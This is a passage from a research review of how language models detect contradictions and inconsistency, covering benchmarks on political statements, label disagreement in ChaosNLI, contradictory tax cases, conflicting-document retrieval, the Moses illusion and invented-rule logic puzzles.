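On statements about capitals, official languages and software companies, the AUROC was between 98% and 100%. In every consistent pair, the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, as with "The capital of Malta is Valletta", and in every inconsistent pair it is a false statement, such as "The capital of Malta is Brasília". A system could therefore score well by spotting repetition or by knowing some geography. Shi and colleagues found that surprisal also worked well on the capitals when they left out the premise.

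They then swapped the two sentences, so that the false statement about Brasília came first and the true one about Valletta second. The pair is still inconsistent, but accuracy fell for Qwen3 4B, the model used for this comparison. The design explains the fall for the version without a premise, because every hypothesis is now a true statement that appears once with each label. The versions with a premise also got worse, even though they had all the information they needed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the real capital interferes when the premise is false. McKenna and colleagues did not count cases like this, where a true hypothesis conflicts with a false premise, but a similar bias towards the familiar fact appears here in a model from 2025.

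In their Malta example, "Valletta" has a surprisal of 0.16 with no premise. Putting "The capital of Malta is Brasília" in front raises it to 2.5, and joining the sentences with "since" and "therefore" raises it to 12.8. Surprisal therefore increases with the conflict, and strongly if the wording makes the connection explicit. But "Brasília" has a surprisal of 18.1 with no premise. A plain falsehood can have a higher surprisal than a real contradiction, so surprisal alone does not separate the two.

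Negation is harder to handle. After "John is not in the kitchen", the hypothesis "John is in the kitchen" should be surprising, yet Llama 3.2 3B assigned "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of any possible next word. A model is more likely to predict a word it has just read, and here that effect outweighed the "not".

Surprisal is therefore better described as another cue than as a measure of understanding. It rises at some conflicts, but also at falsehoods and unfamiliar wording, and it misses conflicts between sentences that repeat each other's words. It is also not a good guide to what the model can work out. After "John is in the bedroom", "kitchen" was again the third most expected word to finish "John is in the". But when Shi and colleagues asked the model directly whether "John is in the bedroom" and "John is in the kitchen" contradicted each other, it correctly answered that they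 did.

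## Political statements and disagreement about what counts as inconsistent

Political positions often conflict without strictly ruling each other out. Germany's Green Party rejected arms deliveries to war zones, then supported them for Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. The far-right AfD wanted fewer farm subsidies, but later wanted to double farmers' diesel refund. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025) uses these cases to introduce a benchmark of 698 pairs of political statements, which tests whether language models can spot such conflicts. Spotting them might help journalists decide what to ask a politician about.

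Most of the statements are demands or promises, so a model can seldom detect inconsistencies by recalling facts instead of comparing the statements. It can't look up, for example, whether shops should open on Sundays. But demands and promises make the correct label harder to define.

### Three types of inconsistency

The model labels each pair of statements unrelated, consistent or inconsistent. "Consistent" is narrower here than in logic, because one statement has to make the other likely, as when someone likes classical music and is going to a classical concert today. A pair is "unrelated" if neither statement affects the other, even though both could be true.

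If the model chooses "inconsistent", it also has to name one of three types:

- **Surface contradiction.** The wording alone is enough to show the conflict. "All kikis are bobable" rules out "This kiki is not bobable", whatever a kiki is.
- **Factual inconsistency.** Seeing the conflict takes outside knowledge. "We will provide extensive social benefits" conflicts with "We will lower all taxes" because governments usually pay for benefits through taxes. The conflict is defeasible, since a government could borrow the money.
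- **Indirect, or value, inconsistency.** The statements pull in opposite directions on some value. A party could vote for stronger data privacy rules and also work on very precise targeted advertising, but such advertising usually depends on collecting a lot of personal data.

Two statements can therefore both be true and still count as inconsistent. This standard is looser than de Marneffe's usual one, which requires that the statements be "very unlikely" to be true together.

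The line between surface contradictions and factual inconsistencies is not always clear. The annotators' guidelines treat opposing weapons for war zones and voting to send 50 tanks to a country under attack as a surface contradiction, although a reader has to know that tanks are weapons. They treat the AfD's position as a factual inconsistency because a reader has to know that a diesel refund is a subsidy, which seems to be much the same kind of knowledge.

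### The unstated premise in a value conflict

Sagimbayeva and colleagues give an example of a conflict that looks at first like no conflict at all. Slightly reworded, the two statements are:

A: The family is the basis of society and deserves special protection.

B: Parents should pay for their children's daycare.

Nothing in A mentions daycare or who should pay for it. To get a conflict, a reader has to add a premise such as:

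V: If the family deserves special protection, parents should not have to pay for daycare.

A and V together imply that parents should not have to pay, which contradicts B. Without V, A and B are consistent.

V plays the same role as the background knowledge K in the Mozart example, but V is a political opinion, whereas almost everyone accepts that a person is born in only one place. A conservative might see A and B as consistent, on the grounds that protecting the family means helping parents raise small children at home and that subsidized daycare works against this. To flag the pair as inconsistent, a model has to add a premise that neither statement contains and predict that most annotators would add it too.

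### How people built and labeled the test

Sagimbayeva and colleagues first searched the web for German parties that had contradicted themselves, but this was slow and turned up few cases. They instead built most of their pairs from material on Wahl-O-Mat and Smartvote, two websites that help German and Swiss voters compare parties or candidates. For surface contradictions, they matched a Wahl-O-Mat statement with a comment from a party that opposed it. For consistent pairs, they used a comment from a party that supported it, and for unrelated pairs, they drew two statements at random. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help find or write factual and value conflicts, then edited the results by hand.

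Using a different recipe for each label can leave cues like those found in SNLI, and the researchers did not run a single-statement baseline to check for them. However, annotators decided the final labels, whatever recipe was used. Twelve people with university degrees labeled 350 pairs each, and the researchers discarded one person's answers as possibly inattentive. At least five people judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common label, breaking ties at random for about 16% of pairs.

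The final set has 183 surface contradictions, 122 factual inconsistencies, 179 value inconsistencies, 96 consistent pairs and 118 unrelated pairs. Agreement between annotators was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.507 for the three main labels. For all five labels, a version of alpha that gives a smaller penalty to disagreements between similar labels was 0.528.

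By mistake, the researchers showed 190 pairs to the same annotators more than once. Some changed their answers, usually from one type of inconsistency to another, and most often from factual to value inconsistency.

### Model scores and the ceiling

They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The table shows the two strongest models. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which compare the predicted and correct labels for one category at a time. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0. The "one person" row compares each annotator's label with the majority of the others.

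| | Unrelated | Consistent | Inconsistent, any type | Surface | Factual | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.548 | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.328 | 0.183 | 0.174 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.525 | 0.707 | 0.633 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.278 |
| One person | 0.503 | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.418 | 0.256 | 0.248 |
| Simulated panel | 0.727 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.675 | 0.573 | 0.591 |

Both models are about as good as one person at telling whether a pair of statements is inconsistent. Naming the type of inconsistency is much harder for both models and people. Llama 3.3 70B does better than the individual annotators on value conflicts, but it also applies that label too often.

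The last row is an estimated ceiling. Sagimbayeva and colleagues simulated new panels by resampling the labels that real annotators had given. They describe scoring each panel against one person's held-out label, but this is the "one person" comparison with extra noise, so it should not produce higher scores. They probably compared the panels with the majority label instead. If so, the ceiling is too high, because the same people's answers shaped both the panels and the majority label.

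### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

Such splits also have sources other than political opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

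If people disagreed only through carelessness, their ratings should scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one bell curve to the ratings for each sentence pair, then a mixture that could have several peaks, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one peak, but 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra peaks generally helped predict the held-back ratings. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

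In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they were given more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Longer texts may have tired the raters, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge, but a paragraph also gives readers more grounds for different conclusions about what the writer meant.

ChaosNLI, the dataset Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs for which only three of the original five labels matched. The new labels changed the majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These changed pairs make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MultiNLI development set.

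Some of these changes corrected a poor label. The original majority judged that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. People remained divided on other pairs, including one whose premise describes men out for a drink and a blonde woman at the bar with "a fabulous face and figure". The hypothesis is that the men didn't appreciate her figure. Fifty-six people labeled the pair a contradiction and 44 labeled it neutral.

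Logical vocabulary explains little of this disagreement. Choi (2026) found in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* that words such as "not", "every" and "most" accounted for only a few percent of the variation between ChaosNLI pairs. People also split over "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Both could easily be true, yet 26 people chose contradiction and 25 chose entailment. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation and individual annotators' traits as possible causes.

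When a model's answer to a pair like the one about the bar is counted as wrong, it may be the answer that 44% of people would give. Nie and colleagues found that the accuracy of 2020 models fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. The models' probabilities also poorly reflected how people's answers were split. On the MultiNLI pairs, they were no closer to the human distribution than a probability of one third for each label would be. This may be partly because developers optimize language models to predict majority labels, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes.

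### Explaining how both statements could be true

Someone who calls an apparently contradictory pair of statements consistent may have thought of a situation that the labelers missed. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" sound incompatible, but both can be true if Cassie has to fetch coffee for her coworkers. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested whether 13 models could come up with explanations that reconcile such pairs.

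The test pairs come from the 275 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI for which contradiction was the most common label. On average, 62% of people chose that label, so a randomly selected person would be marked wrong on about 38% of the 275 pairs. The test uses the 195 pairs that a judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, also labeled contradictory.

Each model had to write one sentence reconciling the premise with the hypothesis. The judge then checked that the explanation did not contradict the premise and that the two together made the hypothesis most likely true. In one pair, the premise is that a single clay pot cooked all of a group's food, and the hypothesis is that the group had multiple pots. The explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was that the pot wore out several times and the group replaced it, and the judge passed it.

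The table shows success rates for five of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 62.6% |

All 13 models did better with reasoning. But among answers with reasoning, each doubling in length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after Chan and colleagues adjusted for the model and for how many people had seen a contradiction. They suspect that overthinking explains this. Models may also write more when a pair of statements is hard for them in ways that the human labels don't capture.

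The odds of success were 12.6% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had called a pair of statements contradictory. This fits the idea that people call a pair contradictory when they can't readily think of a way for both statements to be true.

Passing the test requires more than showing that both statements can be true. "Cassie's coworkers drink a lot of coffee" would allow both statements about her to be true, but it would probably fail because it doesn't make her daily purchases likely. The success rates may therefore understate how often models can find a situation in which both statements are true.

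The judge is also imperfect, but it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. In a sample of 104 explanations, the two researchers agreed on 76%, and the judge agreed with one of them on 77% and the other on 72%. Where the researchers agreed, the judge matched them 82% of the time.

### Missing ability or an untold convention

A low score can mean that a model missed a conflict or that it used a different standard from the labelers. For the political benchmark, Sagimbayeva and colleagues told annotators to imagine the same politician making both statements on the same day. They also told annotators who were torn between two categories to choose the stronger one, so a pair that seemed to fit both "factual" and "surface" should be labeled "surface". The prompt they print for the models contains neither rule.

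A model that was uncertain about such a pair and answered "factual" could lose credit that an annotator following the rule would get. This might explain some of the gap between humans and models on surface contradictions. Rerunning the models with both rules in the prompt would show how much of the gap it explains.

Chan and colleagues provide evidence from newer models. While choosing their judge, they measured how often each model, answering without reasoning, picked the most common human label on MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI:

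| Model | All pairs | At least 70% of people agree | At least 80% agree | At least 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.0% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.1% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3% | 88.3% | 92.4% | 98.3% |

The two larger models make almost no errors on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, though the percentages imply that there are only 57 such pairs. Most of their apparent errors are on contested pairs. They do fairly well even there, since both matched the new majority more often than the majority of the original five labels did, which matched it on only 68% of these pairs.

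Qwen3.5 0.8B, however, gets about 30% of the clearest pairs wrong, even though the prompt defines all three labels. A lack of ability is a more likely explanation for these errors than an unfamiliar convention.

Convention doesn't explain everything the larger models miss, either. Nie and colleagues recruited a second panel of 100 people to judge a sample of 200 MultiNLI pairs, and its majority agreed with the first panel's on 86% of them. People's judgments on contested pairs therefore follow patterns that the models only partly predict. However, the comparison favors the panel over the models because pooling 100 opinions evens out individual quirks.

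For value conflicts, a test could separate the two explanations by stating the premise, V. A researcher could ask a model whether the statements about family and daycare can both be true, then add V and ask whether all three can. If the model reported a conflict only after V was added, this would show that it can compare the statements and that it first answered differently only because it had not assumed V.

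## Tax cases that models solve despite a contradiction

In most of the tests described so far, the model only had to judge how two statements relate. Outside a test, a model usually encounters a contradiction while doing something else, such as filling in a form, without being told to look for one. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models the same contradictory tax cases twice, once to work out the tax and once to check the facts. The models that were best at working out tax usually caught the contradiction when checking, but when solving they usually returned an amount as if the facts were consistent.

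### One couple, three versions

The cases come from SARA, a test of reasoning about US federal tax law. Each describes a taxpayer's circumstances in a few sentences and asks how much tax is due. Sadowski and Chudziak made two kinds of faulty variant from 91 cases. In 78 variants, they removed a number that the calculation needs. In 108 others, based on 59 of the cases, they added a sentence that contradicts a stated fact about marital status, filing status or dependents (people, often children, whom the taxpayer supports).

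In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob earned nothing. They married that February and file separately. Alice's correct tax is $6,621. The variant with a missing fact says that Alice had income but not how much. The contradictory variant gives the amount but says both that the couple file jointly and that they file separately.

The solver received the statute, the case and the question, and had to return either a dollar amount or "null" if the facts did not determine the answer. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for the original case, null when the income was missing, and $6,621 again for the contradictory variant. That amount is the tax for filing separately, so the model apparently used that filing status and ignored the other. Its output did not indicate that it had done so.

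In a separate call, the same model received the same text and had to label it "none" (no problem), "missing" or "contradiction". It chose "contradiction" and named the two filing statuses.

Models cannot use the fact-only shortcut here because they have no stored facts about how this Alice files her taxes. They need the rule that a couple cannot file both jointly and separately for the same year.

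### Solving and checking the same cases

The table shows results averaged over three runs. An amount counts as the clean answer if it is within 10% of the correct tax for the original case.

| Model | Correct on clean cases | Solver abstains on contradictory cases | Solver returns the clean answer on contradictory cases | Checker's detection rate | Checker's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
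| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

The first four are reasoning models, and they answered 89% to 97% of the clean cases correctly. When solving the contradictory cases, they abstained on at most 15% and returned the clean answer on 63% to 76%. Their other answers were different amounts, some of which may come from using the added fact instead of the original one. When checking, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictory cases, with few false alarms.

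The last two were run as direct-answer models and got most of the clean cases wrong. Sadowski and Chudziak suspect that a format allowing only one number leaves such models little room to do the arithmetic. They attribute Claude Sonnet 4.6's frequent abstentions to general uncertainty, because its errors were about the same size on clean and contradictory cases. But error size was measured only on the cases it answered. It abstained on 16.5% of clean cases and 43.2% of contradictory ones, which suggests that the conflict caused some of the abstentions.

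### Conflicts that a further fact could remove

The checkers' success depended heavily on the type of contradiction. These are the detection rates for the four accurate models:

| Type of contradiction | Cases | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.7-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing status | 38 | 94.7% | 97.4% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Marital status | 49 | 83.0% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
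| Dependents | 21 | 31.7% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 58.7% |

If one statement says a couple filed jointly and another says they filed separately for the same year, the two strictly contradict each other. If one says a taxpayer has a child and another says the taxpayer has no dependents, the conflict is defeasible, because a child must meet tests of age, residence and support to count as a dependent. Both statements can be true if, for example, the child is an adult who lives elsewhere and supports herself.

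Some of the checkers' apparent misses may therefore be correct, and a solver that goes ahead with one of these cases isn't necessarily wrong either. A careful accountant would ask how old the child is, and the label "missing" would express the need for that information. The checkers chose "missing" more often than "none" for the dependents cases they failed to flag, but they also chose it for 80% of the clean cases, so it is weak evidence that they detected the problem.

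With only 21 dependents cases, the rates are also imprecise. The 95% interval around GPT-5 mini's 32% runs from 16% to 53%.

The difference between solving and checking is larger without these cases. The four accurate models flagged 86% to 89% of the other 87 cases as contradictory. Even if all of a solver's abstentions were among those 87, it abstained on at most 18% of them.

### What an extra call costs

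Sadowski and Chudziak used the check as a simple safeguard. A second call checks the case, and if it returns "contradiction", the system discards the solver's amount and abstains. This raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 71% and 83% across the six models. For the four accurate models, the share of contradictory cases that still received the clean answer fell to between 11% and 15%.

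The safeguard requires an extra call and lowers accuracy, because it also discards some correct answers to clean cases. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 4.0 for Kimi K2.5, but by 0.4 or less for the other four models. The two direct-answer models had no measurable loss, partly because they had already answered the wrongly flagged cases incorrectly.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common contradictions are. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tax files contain one. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the safeguard would stop about 39 of those 50 files, but also about 52 of the 950 clean ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised no false alarms on the 91 clean cases, so it would do much better if the same were true of other files.

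The safeguard is designed to ignore the label "missing", because acting on it would reject most of the clean cases. The checkers flagged omitted details such as itemized deductions, or whether the taxpayer was blind. A strict reader could ask for these, but the cases are meant to be solvable without them. The models are therefore useful here for detecting contradictions, but not for judging more generally whether a case is fit to solve.

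Another safeguard is to solve each case several times and abstain if the answers differ. With three runs per case on the four accurate models, this caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases and wrongly flagged 3% to 14% of the clean ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because four of the six models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word, so repeated runs are unlikely to differ. Sadowski and Chudziak did not test higher temperatures. At these settings, though, a model that answered according to one side of a contradiction usually did so again.

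### How much the answer format hides

Both calls used the same model and the same 108 texts, so an inability to recognize these conflicts cannot explain most of the gap. But the task was not the only difference between the calls.

One difference is that the solver had no way to comment. If it noticed the two filing statuses, decided that "jointly" was probably a slip, and calculated the tax for filing separately, its output would be the same as that of a model that had missed the contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak did not record the models' reasoning, so their results show that the solvers rarely stopped, but not how often they noticed the contradiction.

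In an earlier study, *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) let models answer in their own words. They hid three incompatible statements in documents of about 5,000 words, such as three different capitals for the invented country of Xaltruvia. On average, the ten models gave a single answer 83% of the time, mentioned more than one 14% of the time, and declined or expressed uncertainty 3% of the time. The share of single answers ranged from 65% for Qwen2.5 32B to 98% for Gemma 2 9B. Models were generally more likely to choose names that appeared several times.

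Kurfalı and Östling's abstract is too broad in saying that models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty". In a trial on 50 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the conflict and usually refused to choose. Kurfalı and Östling then left these two models out of the full experiment, partly to save money, and kept two smaller OpenAI models that rarely mentioned the conflict.

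*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), a follow-up, directly tested the effect of the answer format. It placed two conflicting statements in collections of news articles, such as two different names for the original singer of an invented band. The usual prompt told the model to answer with only the full name. On collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 queries with that instruction and in 1,113 of 3,000 (37%) without it. For the smaller GPT-5 nano, removing the instruction raised the count from 1 to 367.

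The format had therefore prevented many reports of the conflict. Even when GPT-5.2 was free to say more, it gave only one name in 63% of queries. The researchers ran reasoning models at their lowest effort setting and caution that higher settings might give different results.

In his June 2026 talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) used the title phrase to describe a model giving a single answer without revealing that the evidence conflicts. He listed three possible causes but had not yet tested any of them. The model may never represent the conflict, it may represent it early on and then lose it, or something like repetition may override it. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

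### How much the checking prompt gives away

The checking prompt in the tax study is also a hint, because it lists "contradiction" as one of three possible labels. Some of the gap could come from this hint rather than from the change of task. A researcher could separate the two effects by warning the solver about contradictions but still asking it for an answer.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested something similar on older models, using pairs of passages with contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged. In one pair, the passages disagree about whether two or three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The researchers first had the models answer a question from both passages. In a second version, they also told the models to reflect any contradictory information in their answer. In a third, they asked only whether the passages contained a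 conflict that could change the answer. Finally, they edited the passages to remove the conflict and repeated the third version. The table gives the share of correct responses on 48 questions, as judged by people.

| Model | Answers the question | Answers after a warning | Finds the conflict when asked | Confirms there is none after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 43.8% |
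| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% | 77.1% | 47.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% | 4.2% | 83.3% |

The warning helped Llama 3 70B a good deal and GPT-4 hardly at all, and both did far better when their only task was to look for a conflict. This suggests that the task matters, not just the mention of contradictions. The grading exaggerates the difference, though, because an answer counted as correct only if it presented both possibilities without favoring either. A model that mentioned both and then argued for one had plainly noticed the conflict, but got only partial credit.

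The last column shows a more serious problem. GPT-4 correctly judged the edited passages to be free of conflict only 44% of the time, and often made up a contradiction. Mixtral 8x7B had the opposite bias and seldom reported a conflict, whether or not there was one. A high detection rate in this experiment could therefore reflect little more than a tendency to report conflicts. False-alarm rates in the tax study were only between 0% and 5.5%, so it is much stronger evidence that models can find conflicts they do not report when solving a case.

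The tax study's contradictory cases contain an added sentence and its clean cases do not, so a checker might react to a sentence that looks out of place rather than to the contradiction. Adding a harmless sentence to the clean cases would test this, but the study did not include that control. Two results provide some evidence against this explanation. GPT-5 mini identified the actual conflict in Alice and Bob's case, and the checkers labeled at most 4.7% of the missing-fact variants contradictory, even though a language model had rewritten those texts too.

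### Missing facts and contradictory facts

The four accurate models abstained more often when a fact was missing (27% to 92% of variants) than when facts contradicted each other (0% to 15%). Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing fact leaves one step of the calculation without an input, whereas a contradiction gives that step two inputs, and the model can continue with either.

That is plausible, but the study's design cannot confirm it. The missing facts were always numbers, because a reader can often infer a missing category from the rest of the story. The contradictory facts always concerned categories, such as married or unmarried, because two different incomes may look like an estimate and a later correction. The difference in abstention could therefore come from the kind of fact rather than the kind of defect. Solvers also returned the clean answer on at most 1.3% of the missing-fact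 variants, but this is little evidence of caution, since a model cannot work out the tax on an income it hasn't been given.

None of this affects the comparison between solving and checking, which used the same contradictory cases for both. The four accurate models could identify most of the conflicts with few false alarms, yet when asked for the tax they usually returned an amount without any warning. This doesn't establish that they failed to notice the conflicts while solving. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain if the solver could add comments, or if its instructions named conflicting facts as a reason to abstain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those tested.

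There is separate evidence that instructions and training affect how readily models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should decline to answer, or answer only with caveats. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The benchmark covers six situations, including missing details, false premises and questions with no known answer. Contradictory facts are not one of them, so a good score would not show that a model can handle the tax cases. The benchmark also does not rely on invented rules, which would prevent models from using stored facts to answer.

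Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. If the same is true of contradictions, some of the models that solved the tax cases may have noticed the contradiction and answered anyway.

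Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the cause may be training that rewards definite answers. They found that instructions describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more. In the tax study, all four models that usually returned the clean answer were reasoning models, which fits the pattern. But they were also the four most accurate, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability.

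### The Moses illusion

People also overlook errors while answering a question. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. Ignorance doesn't explain the mistake, because people who miss the error later show that they know the story is about Noah (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010, *Memory and the Moses illusion*).

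Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of results. Erickson and Mattson's questions fooled people 52.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% when the questions were turned into statements to judge true or false. These figures came from separate experiments, one on a computer with a time limit and one in a paper booklet, so the change of task may not account for the whole difference.

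In a closer comparison from 1996, Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that people who only had to watch for faulty questions responded correctly to 62% of them, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer. Büttner notes that response bias seems to have played a part. People looking for errors may become more willing to call any question faulty, much as GPT-4 found conflicts in passages that had none.

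The human gap of 22 percentage points is much smaller than the gaps of 61 to 83 points for the four accurate tax models, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to mean much. The Moses question conflicts with something people remember, whereas the text about Alice and Bob contains both of the statements that contradict each other.

A 1993 experiment by Barton and Sanford, also in Büttner's table, is a closer parallel. People read about a disaster and had to say where to bury "the surviving dead". Only 23% noticed that the phrase contradicts itself. In another of their experiments, 76% noticed the problem with burying the survivors of an air crash. Everyone noticed the anomaly when the researchers drew attention to it.

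## Invented rules that no stored fact can help with

The tax law that applies to the invented Alice and Bob is real, and models have probably been trained on a good deal of text about it. Some researchers invent the rules as well. If a test states that every glorp is a fendle, no model can have stored whether that is true, so neither the fact-only shortcut nor the bias towards familiar statements that McKenna and colleagues found can affect its answer.

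*DERELAB* (2026), a test in which later statements can block an earlier conclusion, uses made-up words for this reason. A program generates the words by imitating the letter patterns of real ones, and a filter removes any that are English.

Even meaningless names can reveal part of a puzzle's structure. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Akif Islam, Mohd. Ruhul Ameen and Md. Ekramul Hamid first named the items in their puzzles A, B, C and so on. The alphabetical order hinted at the order of the steps, so they switched to random labels.

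### From X0 to X5

In the puzzle below, X0 to X5, Y0 and Y1 stand for those random labels, and an arrow means that if the first holds, so does the second.

- Rules: X0 → X1, X1 → X2, X2 → X3, X3 → X4, X4 → X5
- Irrelevant rule: Y0 → Y1
- Fact: X0 holds
- Added premise: X2 is false
- Question: is X5 true?

The model has to answer True, False or Indeterminate. Without the added premise, the answer is True, because X0 implies X1, X1 implies X2, and so on up to X5. Adding that premise makes the set inconsistent, because it contradicts X2, which follows from the fact and the first two rules. No two of those four statements conflict on their own, so a model has to combine all four to find the inconsistency.

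Islam and colleagues deliberately placed the conflict at X2. If the added premise denied X5, a model could match it to the question without following the chain.

They tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seven were instruction-tuned and answered directly, and nine were reasoning models. In the first phase, the puzzles were clean chains of 1 to 128 steps. The second phase fixed the chain at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. The third used the five-step chain with a contradiction, described above. Each setting had 20 puzzles in the first two phases and 40 in the third, where the contradiction came before the chain in half the puzzles and after it in the other half. They stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

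Long chains had little effect on accuracy. At 128 steps, fourteen of the sixteen models still got at least 95% of the valid answers right, including all seven instruction-tuned models, which made no mistakes. The lowest score was 70%. Irrelevant rules reduced accuracy somewhat more, but nine models never fell below 95%. The worst result was 65%, for DeepSeek-R1 14B with 64 irrelevant rules.

On contradictory premises, the five smaller instruction-tuned models answered "Indeterminate" in none of 40 puzzles each. Two larger ones, which ran through every setting, did so in none of 320 (Gemma 3 27B) and one of 320 (Mistral Small 3.2 24B). The usual answer was "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. For six of them, Islam and colleagues give separate figures for the two positions, with 20 puzzles in each:

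| Reasoning model | Contradiction before the chain | Contradiction after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 60% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% |

The first four did clearly better when the contradiction came last, close to the question, which looks like a bias toward recent text. This pattern isn't general. gpt-oss 20B scored almost the same in both positions, and DeepSeek-R1 14B (52.5% overall) and the larger setup of Phi-4-reasoning-plus (47.5%) did better when the contradiction came first.

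Models that can follow 128 steps can presumably follow the two steps from X0 to X2, so difficulty with deduction is a poor explanation for the zeros.

### What "Indeterminate" was supposed to mean

The wording of the prompt may be a better explanation. The model is described as a flawless reasoning engine, restricted to the rules provided and required to answer with one of the three words, but the prompt includes no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflict. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that they cannot establish from their results whether a model detected a contradiction internally or understood the intended convention.

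The convention isn't obvious, either, because a logician could defend answering "True". In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every situation where the premises are all true. Inconsistent premises are never all true, so every conclusion follows from them, including both "X5 is true" and "X5 is false".

"True" is also the correct answer to every puzzle in the first two phases. A program that always printed "True" would score 100%, 100% and 0% in the three phases, the same as Gemma 3 27B. Gemma probably did follow the chains, but we can't tell from these scores.

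A model can also answer the contradictory puzzles correctly without noticing a contradiction. Suppose it works backwards from the question. X5 depends on X4, which depends on X3, which depends on X2, and X2 is false. The model could conclude that the rules leave X5 open and answer "Indeterminate" without checking whether X0 makes X2 true. Some of the reasoning models' successes may have happened this way.

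The models' high scores on clean chains show that they weren't always answering "Indeterminate". But none of the clean puzzles contains a statement that something is false, so a model could also pass by answering "Indeterminate" whenever it saw a denial. A simple control would be to add "Y1 is false" to a clean puzzle, which would contradict nothing and leave X5 true.

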